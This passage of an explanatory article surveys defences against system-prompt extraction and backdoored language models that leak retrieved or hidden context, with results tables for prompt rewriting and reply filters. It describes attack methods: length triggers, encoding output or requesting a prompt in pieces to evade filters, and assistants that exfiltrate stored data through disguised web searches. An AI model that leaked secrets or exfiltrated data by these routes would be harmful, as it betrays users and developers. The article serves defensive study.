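They also tested STRIP, which mixes each input with unrelated text several times and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It measures this with entropy, which is high when answers vary and near zero when they don't. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, entropy averaged 0.79 on the clean model and 0.01 on the poisoned one. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the averages were nearly the same (0.98 and 1.04). STRIP's added text, about 60 tokens, pushed the longer inputs past the 90-token threshold and set off the backdoor. A defender who suspects a length trigger could test for it by asking similar questions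 at different lengths.

### Rewording the system prompt

Developers can also write stricter instructions. In April 2026, Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each of their test prompts once, before use. The rewritten prompts forbid partial as well as full disclosure, require the model to refuse requests to transform the secret, and give confidentiality priority over the user's instructions. They don't mention any particular encoding.

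The researchers then repeated their attacks, which ask for the instructions in different formats. The table shows the percentage of prompts that leaked at least partly. The averages are simple means of the published rates for 13 formats.

| Model | Average, before | Average, after | Most effective format, before | Most effective format, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39 | 15 | 96 | 63 |
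| GPT-3.5 | 39 | 13 | 87 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 3 | 63 | 13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 | 41 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral Small | 48 | 5 | 76 | 24 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 53 | 14 | 83 | 57 |
| Granite 4.0 | 29 | 5 | 59 | 29 |

Rewriting clearly helped, but an attacker can try every format, so the last column better shows the remaining risk. On GPT-4.1-mini, 63% of the prompts still leaked under one format. Llama-3-8B improved least, and three of the 13 formats caused more leaks after the rewrite than before. Comparisons between models are rough because the percentages for Mistral, Phi and Granite are consistent with sets of 29, 30 and 34 prompts instead of the full 46. One model both rewrote the prompts and judged the leaks, and the study doesn't report whether stricter prompts caused more refusals of legitimate requests.

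Another version of this defence places protective instructions both before and after the user's query. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, it reduced exact recovery by PLeak only from 95% to 90% on Qwen 2.5, but from 73% to 28% on GPT-2.

Such instructions did almost nothing against a backdoor. When Peng and colleagues instructed their poisoned Gemma-2B model not to repeat anything from its context, exact copying of retrieved documents fell only from 97.0% to 94.6%, and paraphrased copying from 65.4% to 63.2%. Fine-tuning had trained the model to copy when the trigger appeared, and one sentence in the prompt did little to change that. However, Gemma also failed to follow nearly all handcrafted requests to repeat its context, so it may just be poor at following such instructions. A model that follows instructions more closely might comply more often with the instruction not to copy.

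### Checking the reply

An application knows its own hidden text, so it can compare every reply with that text before sending it. The simplest rule is to block a reply if

overlap(reply, hidden text) > τ,

where τ is a threshold the developer chooses. The rule doesn't depend on why the model copied the text, so it applies equally to a clever request, a gradient-optimised one and a trigger.

Peng and colleagues tested such a filter on the same poisoned model. It blocked replies containing more than 95% of the names and technical terms in a retrieved document.

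| Defence | Exact copying succeeded | Paraphrased copying succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| Instruction not to repeat the context | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| Reply filter | 0.0% | 43.0% |

The zero success rate overstates how well the filter works. The researchers count exact copying as successful only if the reply contains more than 95% of those terms, so the filter blocks every success by definition. A reply with 94% of the terms would pass the filter and reveal nearly the whole document, but it would count as a failed attack.

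A paraphrase counts as a leak if it retains at least 61% of the terms, so those that retain between 61% and 95% get through. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but would also block honest answers. When a passenger asks the rail company's assistant about refunds, a good reply uses many of the terms in the refund policy, and a paraphrased leak may use no more of them than a thorough answer does.

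Filters have a similar weakness against optimised requests. Nayan and colleagues tested one that removes leaked prompt text from replies. It cut PLeak's exact recovery rate on Qwen 2.5 from 95% to 11%, but the average ROUGE-L score was still 0.66, so most of the wording still leaked. Attackers can also evade filters by making the model alter or encode its output, as Hui and colleagues did with optimised requests and Chen and colleagues did with a backdoor. They can also request a long prompt in pieces, each too short to reach the filter's threshold.

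A more elaborate defence, PromptKeeper, checks for statistical evidence that a reply depends on the hidden prompt. If it finds any, it has the model answer again with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. In the same tests, exact recovery was at most 1% and similarity of meaning was at most 0.22, where a perfect copy scores 1. PromptKeeper could work well against a backdoor that copies system prompts, because the second reply would reveal only the dummy. However, the tests covered only program-generated requests to models without backdoors.

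Checks on replies also need to cover everything the model sends, including tool calls. The assistants built by Zhang and Pei send out stored data in disguised web searches, which a filter that checks only the visible answer would miss.

### Keeping secrets out of the context

All of these measures leave the secret where the model can read it. Sahu and colleagues note that when a defence shuffles a prompt's layout, an attacker may no longer know where the instructions begin, but the model can still reproduce them. OWASP's advice to keep passwords out of prompts works against both attacks, because a password that never enters the context can't leak from it, whatever the request and whatever the model learned in training. An agent that needs a password-protected service can call a tool whose software supplies the password without showing it to the model.

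The search software can check the user's access rights before it retrieves any documents. If the rail company's assistant searches only documents that the passenger is allowed to read, a backdoor that copies all of them gives that passenger nothing they couldn't already access. The model should not make this check itself, because a handcrafted request or a trigger could change its decision.

Access rights don't help when the user is the victim, since the user's own conversation has to be in the context. In that case, the developer can restrict where data may go, for example by letting the email tool send only to approved addresses or by having a person confirm each message.

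The developer can also give the model less to reveal. The rail assistant can quote a fare without seeing the note that a passenger holds a disability railcard. The booking software can read the note, work out the discount and pass on only the price.
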